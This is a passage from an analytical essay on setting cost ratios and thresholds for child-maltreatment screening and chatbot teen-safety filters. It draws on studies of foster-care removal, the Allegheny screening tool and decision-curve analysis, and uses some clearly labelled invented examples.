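Doyle (2007), in *Child Protection and Child Outcomes*, studied Illinois, where families go to investigators in rotation and some investigators' cases end in foster care more often than others'. Because the assignment is close to random, a difference in outcomes between children assigned to strict and lenient investigators probably comes from the extra removals. In the juvenile delinquency data, 25 percent of children with a lenient investigator (10th percentile) entered foster care, compared with 31 percent of those with a strict one (90th percentile). Suppose 2 more children in every 100 became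 delinquent under the strict investigators. The method would attribute those 2 to the 6 whose placement depended on the assignment, an effect of 33 percentage points. If the difference were 1 in 100, the effect would be 17 points, so a small fluctuation in the data changes the estimate a lot.

Those 6 are the children at the margin, whom some investigators would remove and others would leave at home. Gross and Baron (2021), in *Temporary Stays and Persistent Gains*, applied the same method to Michigan. Helénsdotter (2025), in *Surviving Childhood*, used the near-random assignment of judges in Swedish cases where the parents or the child had refused consent.

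| | Illinois | Michigan | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | Doyle | Gross and Baron | Helénsdotter |
| Children | Aged 5 to 15, mostly investigated in the 1990s, in families on welfare | School-age, over 200,000 investigations, 2008–2016 | 26,579 observations from court files, 2001–2019 |
| Whose strictness varied | Investigators | Investigators | Judges |
| Estimated effect of removal | Delinquency up 35 points; teenage motherhood up 29 points; earnings down $1,296 a quarter | New allegations of maltreatment down 13.2 points, from 25.5 percent; attendance up 6 percent; math scores up 0.36 standard deviations | Deaths by the year the child turns 19 up 6.8 points, from 1.8 percent |

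The Illinois estimates are imprecise. The 95 percent confidence interval for delinquency runs from about 8 to 62 points, and the estimated loss of earnings exceeds the sample's average quarterly earnings of $1,044. Doyle therefore urged caution, though he concluded that children at the margin, especially older ones, tended to do better when they stayed at home. But imprecision doesn't explain the disagreement, because Gross and Baron could statistically rule out harms in Michigan as large as the Illinois estimates. The findings on adult crime also conflict. *Child Protection and Adult Crime* (Doyle, 2007) found lower arrest rates among marginal children who stayed at home, but *Is There a Foster Care-To-Prison Pipeline?* (Baron and Gross, 2022) found that placement reduced arrests and convictions.

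The quality of care is probably part of the reason. At the time, foster children in Illinois stayed in the system longer than those in any other state and changed homes more often than those in all but two. In Michigan the stay averaged 19 months, most of the children went back to their parents, and the gains appeared three to five years after placement. Gross and Baron think the parents had improved, because they had worked with social workers in the meantime and were less likely to mistreat any child years later. In Sweden, Helénsdotter read case notes on the unnatural deaths and found that poor care, such as long breaks in psychiatric treatment, had contributed to more than half of them. Most of the additional deaths were suicides, and they happened while the children were still in care.

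The children differed too. About half of those in the Swedish data had come to court because of their own behavior, including drug use and crime. In Illinois, the estimated effect on delinquency was 45 points for children who were at least ten when investigated, but 8 points for younger ones, which is indistinguishable from zero. Hornstein's California children were all under five. Confirmed victims who stayed at home died of intentional injuries at 10 times the rate of similar unreported children, while those who had spent time in foster care died at 3.5 times that rate. Agencies chose whom to place, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the other three. Removal may plausibly protect a toddler from a violent adult but endanger a suicidal teenager.

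The studies also measure slightly different things. The Swedish judges decided only whether to remove the child, after the local authority had requested removal. American investigators also influence what services a family gets, so the Michigan estimate combines the effects of removal and help for the parents. In a 2024 University of Gothenburg press release, *Research finds increased risk of suicide and crime after court-ordered child removal*, Helénsdotter warned against reading the Swedish results as a reason to end court-ordered care.

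These estimates apply to marginal children, those whose cases divide professionals, and many of these children are in real danger. None of the estimates measures the harm of removing a child from a safe home. If no investigator would remove a child, it makes no difference who is assigned the case, so the method has nothing to compare. Removing such a child presumably does more harm than removing a marginal one, but these studies can't show how much.

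### What a filter can do to a user

The harm that filters for minors can do depends on what the company does with the flag. The third column of the table shows how even a correct flag can do harm.

| Action | If the flag is wrong | If the flag is correct | If there is no flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict content | An adult loses access to lawful material | A teenager may be unable to get information about contraception or drug safety | A missed minor sees material meant for adults |
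| Ask for identification | An adult must hand over a document or a selfie, or stay restricted | A teenager may hand over sensitive data too | A missed minor keeps an adult account |
| Alert a parent | A parent reads danger into a joke or a short story, and the teenager stops confiding | An unsafe parent learns a secret | A teenager in danger gets no help from home |
| Send the police | Officers arrive at a home where nothing is wrong | A visit may frighten a person in crisis | Nobody responds to an emergency |
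| Report suspected child abuse | An innocent person may lose an account and face a criminal investigation | A teenager who shared a picture of themselves may face questioning | The abuse continues |

Users suffer most of these harms. A company may lose a customer who resents having to prove their age, but a user may have to live with the parent who received the alert. Some of the people affected aren't the company's customers, such as the children of a father whom police investigate over a medical photograph.

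The cost ratio compares only misses and false alarms, so it leaves out the harm a correct flag can do. Suppose a teenager asks a chatbot how to tell their parents that they are gay, and also writes about feeling hopeless. Reviewers may be right that the teenager is at risk, but an alert to the parents could still get the teenager thrown out of the house. Raising the threshold wouldn't solve this, because the company could be more certain of the suicide risk and still not know how the parents would react. The company needs another way to respond in these cases, such as offering a confidential crisis line.

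### A life against any number of false alarms

If a child's life outweighed any number of false alarms, the best policy would be to flag everyone. No agency does this. American hotlines screen out more than half of their calls, as Cepuran, Heaton and Harison (2026) note. Many people still believe that no number of false alarms outweighs a child's life, and the belief is persuasive because it compares a death with an inconvenience. For some actions, that comparison is fair. If a false alarm only requires an adult to spend two minutes and take a selfie, it is easy to defend giving a missed child very much more weight than a false alarm.

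In child welfare, however, either error can lead to a child's death. If the Swedish estimate is right, removing 15 more marginal children led to about one additional death. Someone who cares only about saving lives would have to count that death against any lives the removals saved. False alarms can also deter parents from seeking help. In ProPublica's *How Mandatory Reporting Punishes Poor Families* (2023), Kathleen Creamer, a lawyer who represents accused parents in Philadelphia, says that the duty to report has this effect and that frivolous calls make it harder for caseworkers to identify families who need services. Creamer speaks for one side and gives no figures, but a parent who hides an addiction from a doctor is plainly harder to help.

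Flagging more families can lead an agency to find fewer children in danger. Suppose a county can investigate 500 families a month. It flags 500, and 200 of them include a child in danger. It then lowers the threshold and flags 1,000, of which 260 include a child in danger. If investigators can still visit only 500 and choose among the flagged families at random, they will reach about 130 of those children instead of 200. They could avoid this loss by visiting the families with the highest scores first, but they would then visit the same 500 families as under the original threshold.

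Even a correctly flagged child may not receive help. *Identifying children exposed to maltreatment* modeled the use of a medical checklist on 100,000 children. In the model, the checklist identified all 2,000 who may have suffered physical abuse and wrongly flagged 13,230 others. Using American rates of substantiation and follow-up, the review estimated that only 211 of the 2,000 would receive services, or about 63 false positives for each abused child who got help. A county in this position would probably protect more children by improving what happens after a report than by accepting more false alarms.

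### Near certainty before coercion

The opposite view, that the state shouldn't intrude on a family unless it is almost sure a child is in danger, would require the evidence too early if it were the rule for investigations. An agency visits the home because a phone call and a set of records can't settle the matter. Even when a child had the AFST's top score, only about 55 percent of referrals ended in placement. A county that required 95 percent certainty before a visit would be treating one needless visit as if it were as bad as 19 missed children, which few people would accept.

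The view is much stronger for removal, where the agency has already investigated and the intrusion is severe. Washington State moved in this direction with a law that has required stronger grounds for court-ordered removal since July 2023. Child Welfare Monitor's *A Fatal Collision* criticizes the law as part of a dismantling of child protection during an opioid epidemic, though B.B.'s death can't be blamed on it because B.B. died four months before it took effect. The Michigan results give the critics some support, because children in borderline cases there were better off for having been removed, and a stricter standard would have kept many of them at home. In a system like the Swedish one, the same standard might have saved lives. How sure a court should be before removing a child therefore depends partly on the care the child would enter.

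### Who gets the blame

Agencies and companies also have their own reasons for preferring one error to the other. When a child dies in a family the agency knew about, the case file shows who closed the case and when. Hornstein describes how public outcry follows quickly, and how official review teams then look for flawed decisions in the cases of children who died, without comparing them to similar cases in which the child lived. A needless investigation seldom makes the news, and the family may not want anyone to know about it.

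Saxena and Guha (2023), in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, note that agencies are criticized both for harming the children they remove and for failing to remove children who then die, and that this has pushed them toward algorithms. The AFST's procedures, however, lean toward avoiding misses. According to Child Welfare Monitor's *Using algorithms in child welfare*, a screener needs a supervisor's approval to close a referral that meets the high-risk rule, but not to investigate one that the tool recommends closing. The rule makes sense if misses are worse than false alarms, but it also lets a worker who fears blame avoid it easily by opening an investigation, which burdens the family.

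A company's incentives depend on the kind of screening. If an age check bothers too many adults, the company loses paying users, so it has a reason to tolerate missing some minors. When a flag concerns suicide or abuse, the company may fear a lawsuit over a case it ignored more than complaints about alerts it sent. Passing the case to a parent or the police then protects the company, whether or not it helps the teenager.

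Public reaction is a poor guide to the right ratio, because people hear mainly about one kind of error. Child Welfare Monitor quotes a Minnesota report on child deaths that cites readers' outrage as evidence that professional norms have drifted from the community's. Those readers had heard about children the system failed to protect, and they might have reacted differently to a report on families that investigators had visited for no reason.

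### What families and caseworkers consider fair

Another approach is to ask the people affected. In *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems*, Cheng, Bullock and colleagues (2021) interviewed 12 parents and social workers. They showed participants pairs of cases and asked whether a tool should treat the two alike. They also asked about three rules for characteristics such as race: the tool should ignore them, flag equal shares of each group, or have equal false positive and false negative rates across groups. Participants slightly preferred equal error rates, but they hardly agreed on most of the pairs.

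Twelve people can't represent a county, and the rule they preferred, equal error rates across groups, doesn't set the cost ratio. A tool that missed nine out of ten harmed children in every group would satisfy the rule if its false positive rates were also equal. The participants' disagreement over individual cases is more informative, because it suggests that a designer who asks a few people for "the community's" ratio will get an answer that depends on which people were asked.

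For caseworkers, fairness also concerns how a decision is reached. Saxena and Guha spent two years observing an agency where staff had to feed data to algorithms and then do extra work to repair the disruption this caused. A simple tool built around the staff's own judgment served them better, though it took considerable investment to use properly. Saxena and Guha also cite an audit of the AFST in which the ACLU objected that the developers' design choices, of which the choice among LASSO, random forest and XGBoost is a small example, amounted to policy made outside democratic control. An agency can answer the objection by publishing the ratio it used and its reasons, so that people who disagree know what to challenge.

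### A ratio for each action

How many false positives are acceptable to avoid missing one child depends on what will happen to the people flagged. A county might accept dozens of needless record checks to find one child in danger, but far fewer needless home visits, and almost no needless removals. It might also set a different ratio for toddlers than for teenagers. The same score can inform all of these decisions, but they can't all use the same ratio.

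The number of false alarms worth accepting also depends on what a chatbot does when it detects a message about suicide. Showing a crisis line number to someone who was writing song lyrics briefly annoys them, so a company might accept 1,000 needless displays for each teenager it would otherwise miss. It might accept only 20 needless alerts to parents, and 3 needless police visits. These numbers are invented, and reasonable people would choose others, but most would put the actions in the same order. If the teenager has written that a parent beats them, no ratio justifies alerting that parent, because the alert is most dangerous when the flag is correct.

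## Setting the threshold

A cost ratio can be turned into a threshold with a short calculation. Take a model that puts the probability that a child is in danger at 10 percent. If the county visits the home, there is a 90 percent chance that the visit is a false positive. If it stays away, there is a 10 percent chance of a false negative. Write p for the probability of harm, C_FP for the cost of a false positive and C_FN for the cost of a false negative. The expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × C_FP, and the expected cost of doing nothing is p × C_FN. Acting is the better choice when doing nothing has the higher expected cost, which rearranges to:

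p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The cutoff depends only on the ratio of the harm from a miss to the harm from a false positive, since doubling both doesn't change the cutoff. If one miss is as bad as R false positives, the cutoff is 1 / (1 + R). An R of 1 gives a cutoff of 50 percent, an R of 9 gives 10 percent, and an R of 99 gives 1 percent.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, set out the general form of this rule for machine learning. The rule often favors acting on a case that is probably harmless. In Elkan's example, a bank refuses a large credit card payment that is most likely legitimate.

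### Measuring each cost against the right decision

The two costs in the formula are differences. C_FP is how much worse a needless action is than leaving a harmless case alone, and C_FN is how much worse a miss is than acting on a real case. If a teenager in danger will suffer 100 units of harm when nobody acts, and a call to the parents would reduce this to 40, C_FN is 60. If a needless call does 3 units of harm, the ratio of C_FN to C_FP is 20 and the cutoff is 4.8 percent. Using the full 100 units as C_FN would lower the cutoff to 2.9 percent and lead to many calls that did more harm than good.

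The threshold depends on how well the response works. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a drug that prevents heart attacks but has a 1 percent risk of an equally serious side effect. If the drug cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth, it is worth taking only for patients whose risk is at least 10 percent. If it cuts the risk by a fifth, the threshold falls to 5 percent. By the same logic, an agency whose visits rarely help anyone should have a higher threshold than an agency with good services, even if both care equally about children.

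C_FN can even be negative, as it is when the action is alerting an abusive parent. Elkan's conditions for a reasonable set of costs rule out a negative C_FN. If C_FN is negative but the other conditions hold, the best policy is never to take the action, whatever the probability.

### Probabilities and ranks

The rule works only if the model's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that they match how often the outcome occurs. For example, 80 percent of the cases that a model rates at 80 percent should be positive (*Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, 2025).

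A model can rank cases well without being calibrated. Vickers and colleagues point out that dividing all of a model's risk estimates by 10 wouldn't change the order of the patients, so the usual measure of ranking quality would stay the same. But a doctor would tell a man with a 40 percent risk of aggressive prostate cancer that his risk was 4 percent, and he might decline a biopsy he needed. Overconfident models are also a problem. According to *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026), a fixed cost-based cutoff can't guarantee error rates when the probabilities are wrong.

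Filters for rare harms are prone to this problem because developers often train them on data in which harmful examples are much more common than in real life. Elkan gives a correction. For example, a filter might be trained on messages of which half came from teenagers in danger, then used on accounts of which only 1.5 in 1,000 belong to such a teenager. An estimate of 90 percent means odds of 9 to 1 in the training data. Multiplying those odds by the real odds of danger, 1.5 to 998.5, gives about 1 to 74, or a probability of 1.3 percent. To act at a true probability of 4.8 percent, the company would have to set the filter's cutoff at 97 percent. The correction assumes that only the base rate has changed, and that dangerous and harmless messages look the same in use as in training.

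*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that users of a calibrated model know how to move the threshold if the base rate or the cost ratio changes. They don't have to retrain the model.

A case's risk rank doesn't show how much its risk differs from another case's. On the Allegheny Family Screening Tool's scale, two cases that both score 19 may differ more in risk than a case scoring 6 and a case scoring 10, according to Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues (2018) in *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening*. They add that the choice of scale "was not a principled decision."

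The Colorado tool that Grimon and Mills studied used the same kind of scale but also displayed the probability of removal. A score of 1 meant a probability below 0.5 percent, 15 meant 14 percent, and 20 meant 48 percent. Anyone who read 15 out of 20 as a 75 percent risk would have overestimated it more than fivefold. The workers knew that the scale was uneven, but they appear to have discussed only the score in their meetings.

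A cutoff based on rank also sets the share of cases flagged rather than the level of risk that triggers a flag. If all the families in a county became safer and the developers redrew the bands, a rule for the top 15 percent would flag as many families as before. If the developers leave the bands alone, the scores gradually stop showing how a case ranks among current ones. The ACLU found that in 2021 a score of 20 still meant a child ranked in the top 5 percent of a dataset of referrals from 2010 to 2014.

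A county that has only ranks can still apply the cost rule by looking up how often the outcome followed each score in recent cases. Elkan similarly recommends choosing the cutoff by testing it on data when a model ranks cases correctly but gives extreme probabilities.

### A million teenage accounts

An invented example shows how the choice of threshold affects errors when the harm is rare. A chatbot company screens 1,000,000 teenage accounts, of which 1,500 belong to teenagers in danger. When the filter flags an account, a counselor calls the parents. The company has tested three threshold settings. The last row is the number of false alerts (false positives) plus 20 times the number of missed teenagers.

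| | Strict | Middle | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 60% | 77% | 90% |
| Specificity | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99% |
| Teenagers found | 900 | 1,150 | 1,350 |
| Teenagers missed | 600 | 350 | 150 |
| False alerts | about 1,000 | 3,250 | 9,985 |
| Precision | 47% | 26% | 12% |
| Total cost at a ratio of 20 | about 13,000 | 10,250 | 12,985 |

False alerts rise tenfold from the strict setting to the loose one, although specificity falls by less than one percentage point. At the loose setting, about seven in eight calls go to parents whose child is safe.

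The loose setting finds 450 more teenagers than the strict setting but produces nearly 9,000 more false alerts, about 20 for each extra teenager found. If those were the only two options, the company should choose the loose setting only if it considers a miss more than about 20 times as bad as a false alert.

At that ratio, the middle setting is better than both the strict and loose ones, because 20 is an average over accounts with very different risks. Moving from strict to middle adds 9 false alerts for each extra teenager found, which is well under 20. Moving from middle to loose adds about 34, which is too many. The best threshold is the point at which finding one more teenager adds exactly 20 false alerts. Accounts at that point have a 1 in 21 chance of belonging to a teenager in danger, which is the 4.8 percent that the formula gives.

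### When staff can't follow up every flag

The middle setting requires 4,400 calls. If the counselors have time for only 1,900, the company has to use something close to the strict setting. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) shows that a program with fixed capacity finds the most people in need by ranking everyone by their probability of need and working down the list until capacity runs out. The threshold is then the probability of the 1,900th account, so a company with a ratio of 20 would call the same families as a company with a ratio of 200.

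Whether to hire more counselors still depends on the cost ratio. The next 2,500 accounts on the list include 250 teenagers in danger. At a ratio of 20, finding them would justify 5,000 false alerts, and calling all 2,500 accounts would produce only 2,250, so the company should hire if it can justify the salaries. The 6,935 accounts after those include 200 teenagers in danger. Finding them would justify 4,000 false alerts, but the calls would produce 6,735. These calls would do more harm than good even if the extra counselors worked for free, so a company that already employed them should give them other work. At a ratio of 50, the same calls would be worth making.

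Some capacity limits can be relaxed. Singh, Shah and Vickers (2023), in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, consider a hospital with only three intensive care beds, a limit that greatly reduces the benefit of a model that predicts who needs one. Converting surgical beds for patients at very high risk recovers some of the benefit, but a mistake then does more harm because it takes a bed from a surgical patient. A county could likewise borrow investigators from other work for its most worrying referrals, setting a higher cutoff for using them than for using its regular staff.

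Fixing the sensitivity an agency wants can also cause trouble, because the workload then varies. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements*, a study of deaths in intensive care, tested one model on several sets of patients. In one dataset, finding 90 percent of the deaths meant flagging 37 of every 100 patients. In another it meant flagging 75, which the paper described as impractical. Limiting the flags to 10 percent of patients kept the workload constant, but the model then found 52 percent of deaths in the first dataset, with a precision of 55 percent, and 34 percent in the second, with a precision of 32 percent. A county that copies another county's threshold should likewise expect either its caseload or its number of missed cases to differ from what the other county saw.

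An agency can also spend money on improving the model instead of hiring staff. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues compared the two options in theory and with records of hundreds of thousands of German jobseekers, some of whom became long-term unemployed. Better prediction helped most when the model explained almost none or almost all of the variation in outcomes. In their mathematical model, if a predictor explains between 15 and 85 percent of the variation and the agency can reach no more people than are in need, a small increase in capacity finds at least as many people in need as an equally small improvement in prediction. *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion for programs with very limited resources. It argues that if help mostly does good, it is better to help two people than to work hard to identify the one who would benefit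 most.

Both arguments depend on false positives doing little harm. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues assume they do none, which is reasonable for an offer of job training but not for an investigation. Better prediction can help a child protection agency find more children at risk and also spare families unnecessary visits.

### A different cutoff for each response

The invented ratios in the previous section were 1,000 for showing a crisis line, 20 for alerting parents and 3 for sending the police. The formula converts them into cutoffs of 0.1 percent, 4.8 percent and 25 percent. One filter can support all three responses. The table groups the million accounts by estimated probability of danger, using invented figures that fit the settings above.

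| Probability of danger | Response | Teenagers in danger | Other teenagers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% or more | Send the police | 750 | 500 |
| 4.8% to 25% | Call the parents | 400 | 2,750 |
| 0.1% to 4.8% | Show a crisis line | 320 | 46,735 |
| Below 0.1% | Do nothing | 30 | 948,515 |

Only 30 of the 1,500 teenagers in danger now get no response, compared with 350 under the middle setting, and the same number of families get a needless call or visit. The improvement comes from the crisis line, which does so little harm that the company can show it to nearly 47,000 teenagers who don't need it. At a ratio of 1,000, even showing it to all one million users would be better than showing it to nobody. But a crisis line is a weak response, and many of the 320 additional teenagers who now get a response may ignore it, so the company shouldn't count them as protected.

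The ratio for a stronger response depends on what the company would otherwise do. If it would otherwise call the parents, the ratio for a police visit compares the extra protection the visit gives a teenager with the extra harm it does if the flag is wrong. If a call would achieve half as much as a visit, the ratio for sending the police falls from 3 to about 1.6, and the cutoff rises from 25 percent to almost 40 percent. A company that set each cutoff by comparing the response with doing nothing would send the police too often.

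Allegheny County uses different predictions for different responses. *AI Mismatches* (2025) contrasts the AFST, whose errors can contribute to a family's separation or a child's death, with Hello Baby, which offers three levels of support that families can refuse. It concludes that moderate-quality data are enough for Hello Baby. The cost rule sets a cutoff on the probability of harm, not on the share of cases flagged. Hello Baby reserves its most intensive services for the top 5 percent of newborns, while the AFST's high-risk rule covered about 24 percent of referrals. The smaller share doesn't show that Hello Baby's cutoff requires a higher probability of harm, because most newborns are at little risk, while the families in the AFST's data have already been reported.

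Cases with mid-range probabilities can also go to a person instead of triggering an automatic response. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* criticizes traditional methods for forcing a decision on every case, even when the prediction is uncertain. The 2019 version of the AFST left most cases open, with 72 percent of referrals falling under neither the high-risk nor the low-risk rule, according to Vaithianathan and colleagues.

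### Comparing systems when people disagree about the ratio

Agencies often have to choose between systems before anyone has agreed on a ratio. Decision curve analysis, which medical researchers introduced in 2006, lets them compare systems over a range of ratios. It uses a measure called net benefit, which Vickers and colleagues define as:

net benefit = sensitivity × base rate − (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate) × w

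Here w is the odds at the cutoff, which is 1 divided by the cost ratio. Net benefit is the share of all cases that are correct flags, minus the share that are false positives multiplied by w to reflect their relative importance. A net benefit of 0.07 is as good as finding 7 real cases in every 100 people with no false positives.

The strict and loose settings could be two vendors' products that the buyer can't adjust. The table gives the net benefit of each per million accounts.

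| Cost ratio | Cutoff | Strict product | Loose product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16.7% | 700 | −647 |
| 10 | 9.1% | 800 | 351 |
| 20 | 4.8% | 850 | 851 |
| 50 | 2.0% | 880 | 1,150 |

A decision curve plots these figures, with the cutoff on the horizontal axis and a line for each system. If everyone believes that a miss is at least 30 times as bad as a false alert, they can buy the loose product without agreeing on an exact ratio. If some favor a ratio of 10 and others 50, the choice depends on which ratio they adopt, and better test data won't settle that.

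The analysis also compares each system with the two simplest policies, flagging nobody and flagging everybody. Flagging nobody has a net benefit of zero, so the loose product, which has a negative net benefit at a ratio of 5, is worse than no filter. Vickers and colleagues cite a real prostate cancer model that did worse than giving a biopsy to every man at elevated risk, because it underestimated the risk.

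Vickers and colleagues warn against choosing the threshold from the curve, because the curve contains no information about how bad a miss is. It would be a mistake, for example, for a buyer to act only above 5 percent because the strict product looks best there. The people responsible should first settle on a reasonable range of ratios and then read the curve within that range. A practical way to find the range is to ask how many cases someone would pursue to find one real one. In Vickers and colleagues' example, a doctor who would do no more than 10 biopsies to find one aggressive cancer has a cutoff of 10 percent and a ratio of 9, because 9 of the 10 biopsies would be false positives.

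Comparing two systems doesn't require a ratio if one makes fewer errors of both kinds. Using later removals as the measure of harm, Rittenhouse and colleagues found that false positive and false negative rates both fell in Allegheny County after the AFST was introduced. The fall in false negatives came from high-risk referrals, and the fall in false positives from low-risk and medium-risk ones. By this measure, that is an improvement at any ratio, though a critic may still object to using later removals to measure harm.

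### Reading a ratio back from a cutoff

Many agencies never state a ratio, but an auditor can calculate it from the cutoff. If an agency acts when the probability exceeds p, the implied ratio is (1 − p) / p. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* uses this formula to explain its range of cutoffs. Acting at 5 percent treats a missed cancer as about 19 times as bad as an unnecessary referral for further tests, and acting at 30 percent treats it as about 2.3 times as bad. A county that used the Colorado tool to investigate every child with a score of 15 or more would have a cutoff of 14 percent and an implied ratio of about 6.

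The calculation requires the probability at the cutoff, which agencies seldom publish. Precision is easier to find but gives the wrong answer, because it averages in cases far above the cutoff. The loose setting's precision of 12 percent would suggest a ratio of about 7, but that setting adds at least 34 false alerts for each of the last teenagers it finds.

Even a correct calculation may not reveal what anyone believes, because the cutoff may reflect how many investigators the county can afford, or a regulator may have limited error rates, as New York has for age checks. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a plan to lower the AFST's cutoff from the top 15 percent of cases to the top 25 percent, but they don't explicitly weigh the consequences of different trade-offs. The plan alone therefore doesn't show that county officials had started to care more about missed children.

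Poor calibration can produce a ratio that nobody intended. In a copy of the first AFST that Chouldechova and colleagues tested, 50 percent of investigated Black children with a score of 20 were removed from home, compared with 30 percent of White children. A cutoff at 20 would therefore imply a ratio of about 1 for Black children and 2.3 for White children. The county would seem to consider it worse to miss a White child, but the difference comes from how the score was built.

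The choice of outcome matters just as much. In the Colorado example, the implied ratio is 6 if every visit that isn't followed by a removal counts as needless. If 40 percent of children with that score would benefit from a visit, including those whom services could protect at home, the implied ratio is 1.5. An auditor who has calculated a ratio should therefore ask the agency whether it would accept that tradeoff, in this case six visits that don't lead to a removal for each one that does, and if not, why the cutoff is where it is.

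## Dividing the decision between caseworkers and an algorithm

A cutoff determines what software recommends, but in child welfare a person usually decides what happens next. In the AFST's first year and a half, the highest scores produced a notice that called the referral a "mandatory" screen-in. Staff investigated only 66 percent of the referrals with this notice, although closing the rest required a supervisor's approval. Staff may have been correcting the tool's mistakes or rejecting good predictions, and a software fault gave researchers a way to find out which.

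### When the displayed score was wrong

After the launch, some of the tool's live database queries returned zeros instead of the correct counts, so a parent with several earlier cases could look like a parent with none. Screeners didn't know about the fault. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores screeners had seen with scores recalculated from corrected records, using 11,802 referrals in which staff were free to decide. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right. The rest made it possible to study how screeners responded to wrong scores without introducing errors deliberately, which would have been unethical.

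For referrals with the same displayed score between 11 and 15, screeners' investigation rates differed depending on whether the score was correct. If screeners had simply followed the display, the rates would have been the same.

| Displayed score of 11 to 15 | Share screened in | Share of those later opened for services |
|---|---|---|
| Too low | Almost 60% | More than half |
| Correct or too high | About 30% | 15% |

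The last column suggests that screeners had good reason to investigate the underscored families, because investigators, who never saw the score, opened cases for most of them. Among referrals that should have carried the mandatory notice, screeners investigated about the same share whatever score they saw, even one more than 12 points too low.

They were less good at correcting scores that were too high. When the notice appeared by mistake, they still investigated 57 percent of the families, not far below the 66 percent for all referrals with the notice.

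Screeners had information that the faulty score lacked, because they had heard the caller and could look up the family's correct history in the county's data system. Many had also done the job for years without a score. The tool gave no reasons for its score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues are unsure whether reasons would have helped. A list of the inputs might have exposed the zeros, or it might have persuaded screeners that they didn't need to check the records themselves.

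The study doesn't show that screeners recognized particular scores as wrong. They may have formed their own view of each family and given the score little weight, which would produce much the same pattern. Another limitation is that some recalculated scores differed from the originals because the county's information had changed since the call, for example about who the perpetrator was. An investigation can turn up such information, so an investigated family could get a higher recalculated score, making the original look too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues thought these changes mattered less than the failed queries, but the changes could account for part of the gap between 60 and 30 percent.

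### Experience and habit

Screeners hired after the launch had never done the job without a score, but they seem to have been about as good as senior screeners at noticing when it didn't fit the family. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, compared 11 senior screeners, who had worked both before and after the launch, with 16 junior screeners hired later and 49 temporary workers. The juniors encountered the fault too, because it lasted until February 2019. Among referrals without the mandatory notice, all three groups investigated underscored families 14 to 15 percentage points more often than families with correct scores, after adjusting for the allegation and other details of the referral.

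Senior screeners also investigated more families at every score. At a score of 13, which is close to the average, the estimates imply that seniors investigated similar referrals about 6 percentage points more often than juniors did. Juniors followed the score a little more closely, with each additional point raising the chance of an investigation by 1.1 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for seniors. Cheng and Chouldechova had no reliable record of maltreatment, so they couldn't tell whether the seniors' extra investigations protected children or disturbed families needlessly. They also couldn't observe an office in which nobody remembers working without the tool, since the juniors had experienced colleagues to learn from. They urge agencies with high staff turnover to preserve the knowledge of experienced screeners.

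Interviews and recordings help explain why workers depart from scores. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) quotes a worker who said that a prison term ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today," and credits such judgments with narrowing racial gaps. A model that counts old convictions can't make that distinction unless its developers build it in. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues interviewed Allegheny screeners for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022) and showed that workers can find such a tool obstructive and treat it as an adversary. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (2026), Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues used verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that workers disregarded mid-range scores but paid attention to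 extreme ones. If that is typical, a small improvement in a tool's mid-range accuracy may change very few decisions.

### What the 2019 evaluation found

Good overrides don't prove that the tool improved decisions overall, so the county commissioned Stanford researchers to test whether it did. *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019) compared about 31,000 children referred in the 19 months before the launch with about 34,000 referred between December 2016 and May 2018. It counted an investigation as accurate if the agency then took further action or somebody referred the child again within 60 days, and a closed referral as accurate if nobody referred the child again in that time.

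| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate investigations | 42.9% | 46.6% |
| Accurate closures | 85.0% | 84.3% |
| Children screened in | 48.2% | 46.2% |

The county investigated about 24 more children a month who met the accuracy test, according to an estimate that adjusts for changes in the families referred. About 11 more a month had their referrals closed and were then referred again, though chance could explain that increase. The gain in accurate investigations was largest at the start and partly faded. Workload didn't rise, but the share of children screened in had been falling before the launch and then stopped falling, so that share might have been lower without the tool.

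The county had also hoped that screeners' decisions would become more alike, since every screener would see the same score for the same family. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince found no significant change in how much results varied among the 11 screeners with enough referrals in both periods to compare, though with so few screeners they could have missed a moderate improvement. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services offered two other explanations. It had given screeners a larger role in the decision when it introduced the tool, which left more room for individual judgment, and screeners often disagreed with the score. They investigated 61 percent of referrals in the mandatory range and 31 percent of those rated low-risk.

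A before-and-after study can't separate the tool's effects from those of other changes. When the county introduced the AFST, it also stopped requiring a preliminary home visit for every household with a child aged four to six, and the small rise in children being referred again after a closed referral was concentrated in that age group. The faulty queries also ran throughout the post-launch period. The evaluation therefore measured a new procedure built around a partly broken tool, and a working tool might have done better.

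### A randomized trial in Colorado

Grimon and Mills avoided most of these problems by randomizing which families' scores the workers could see. Their trial ran in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022 and included 4,681 children on 2,832 referrals. Households that were reported again kept their original assignment. For families in the control group, workers opened the same tool but saw no score.

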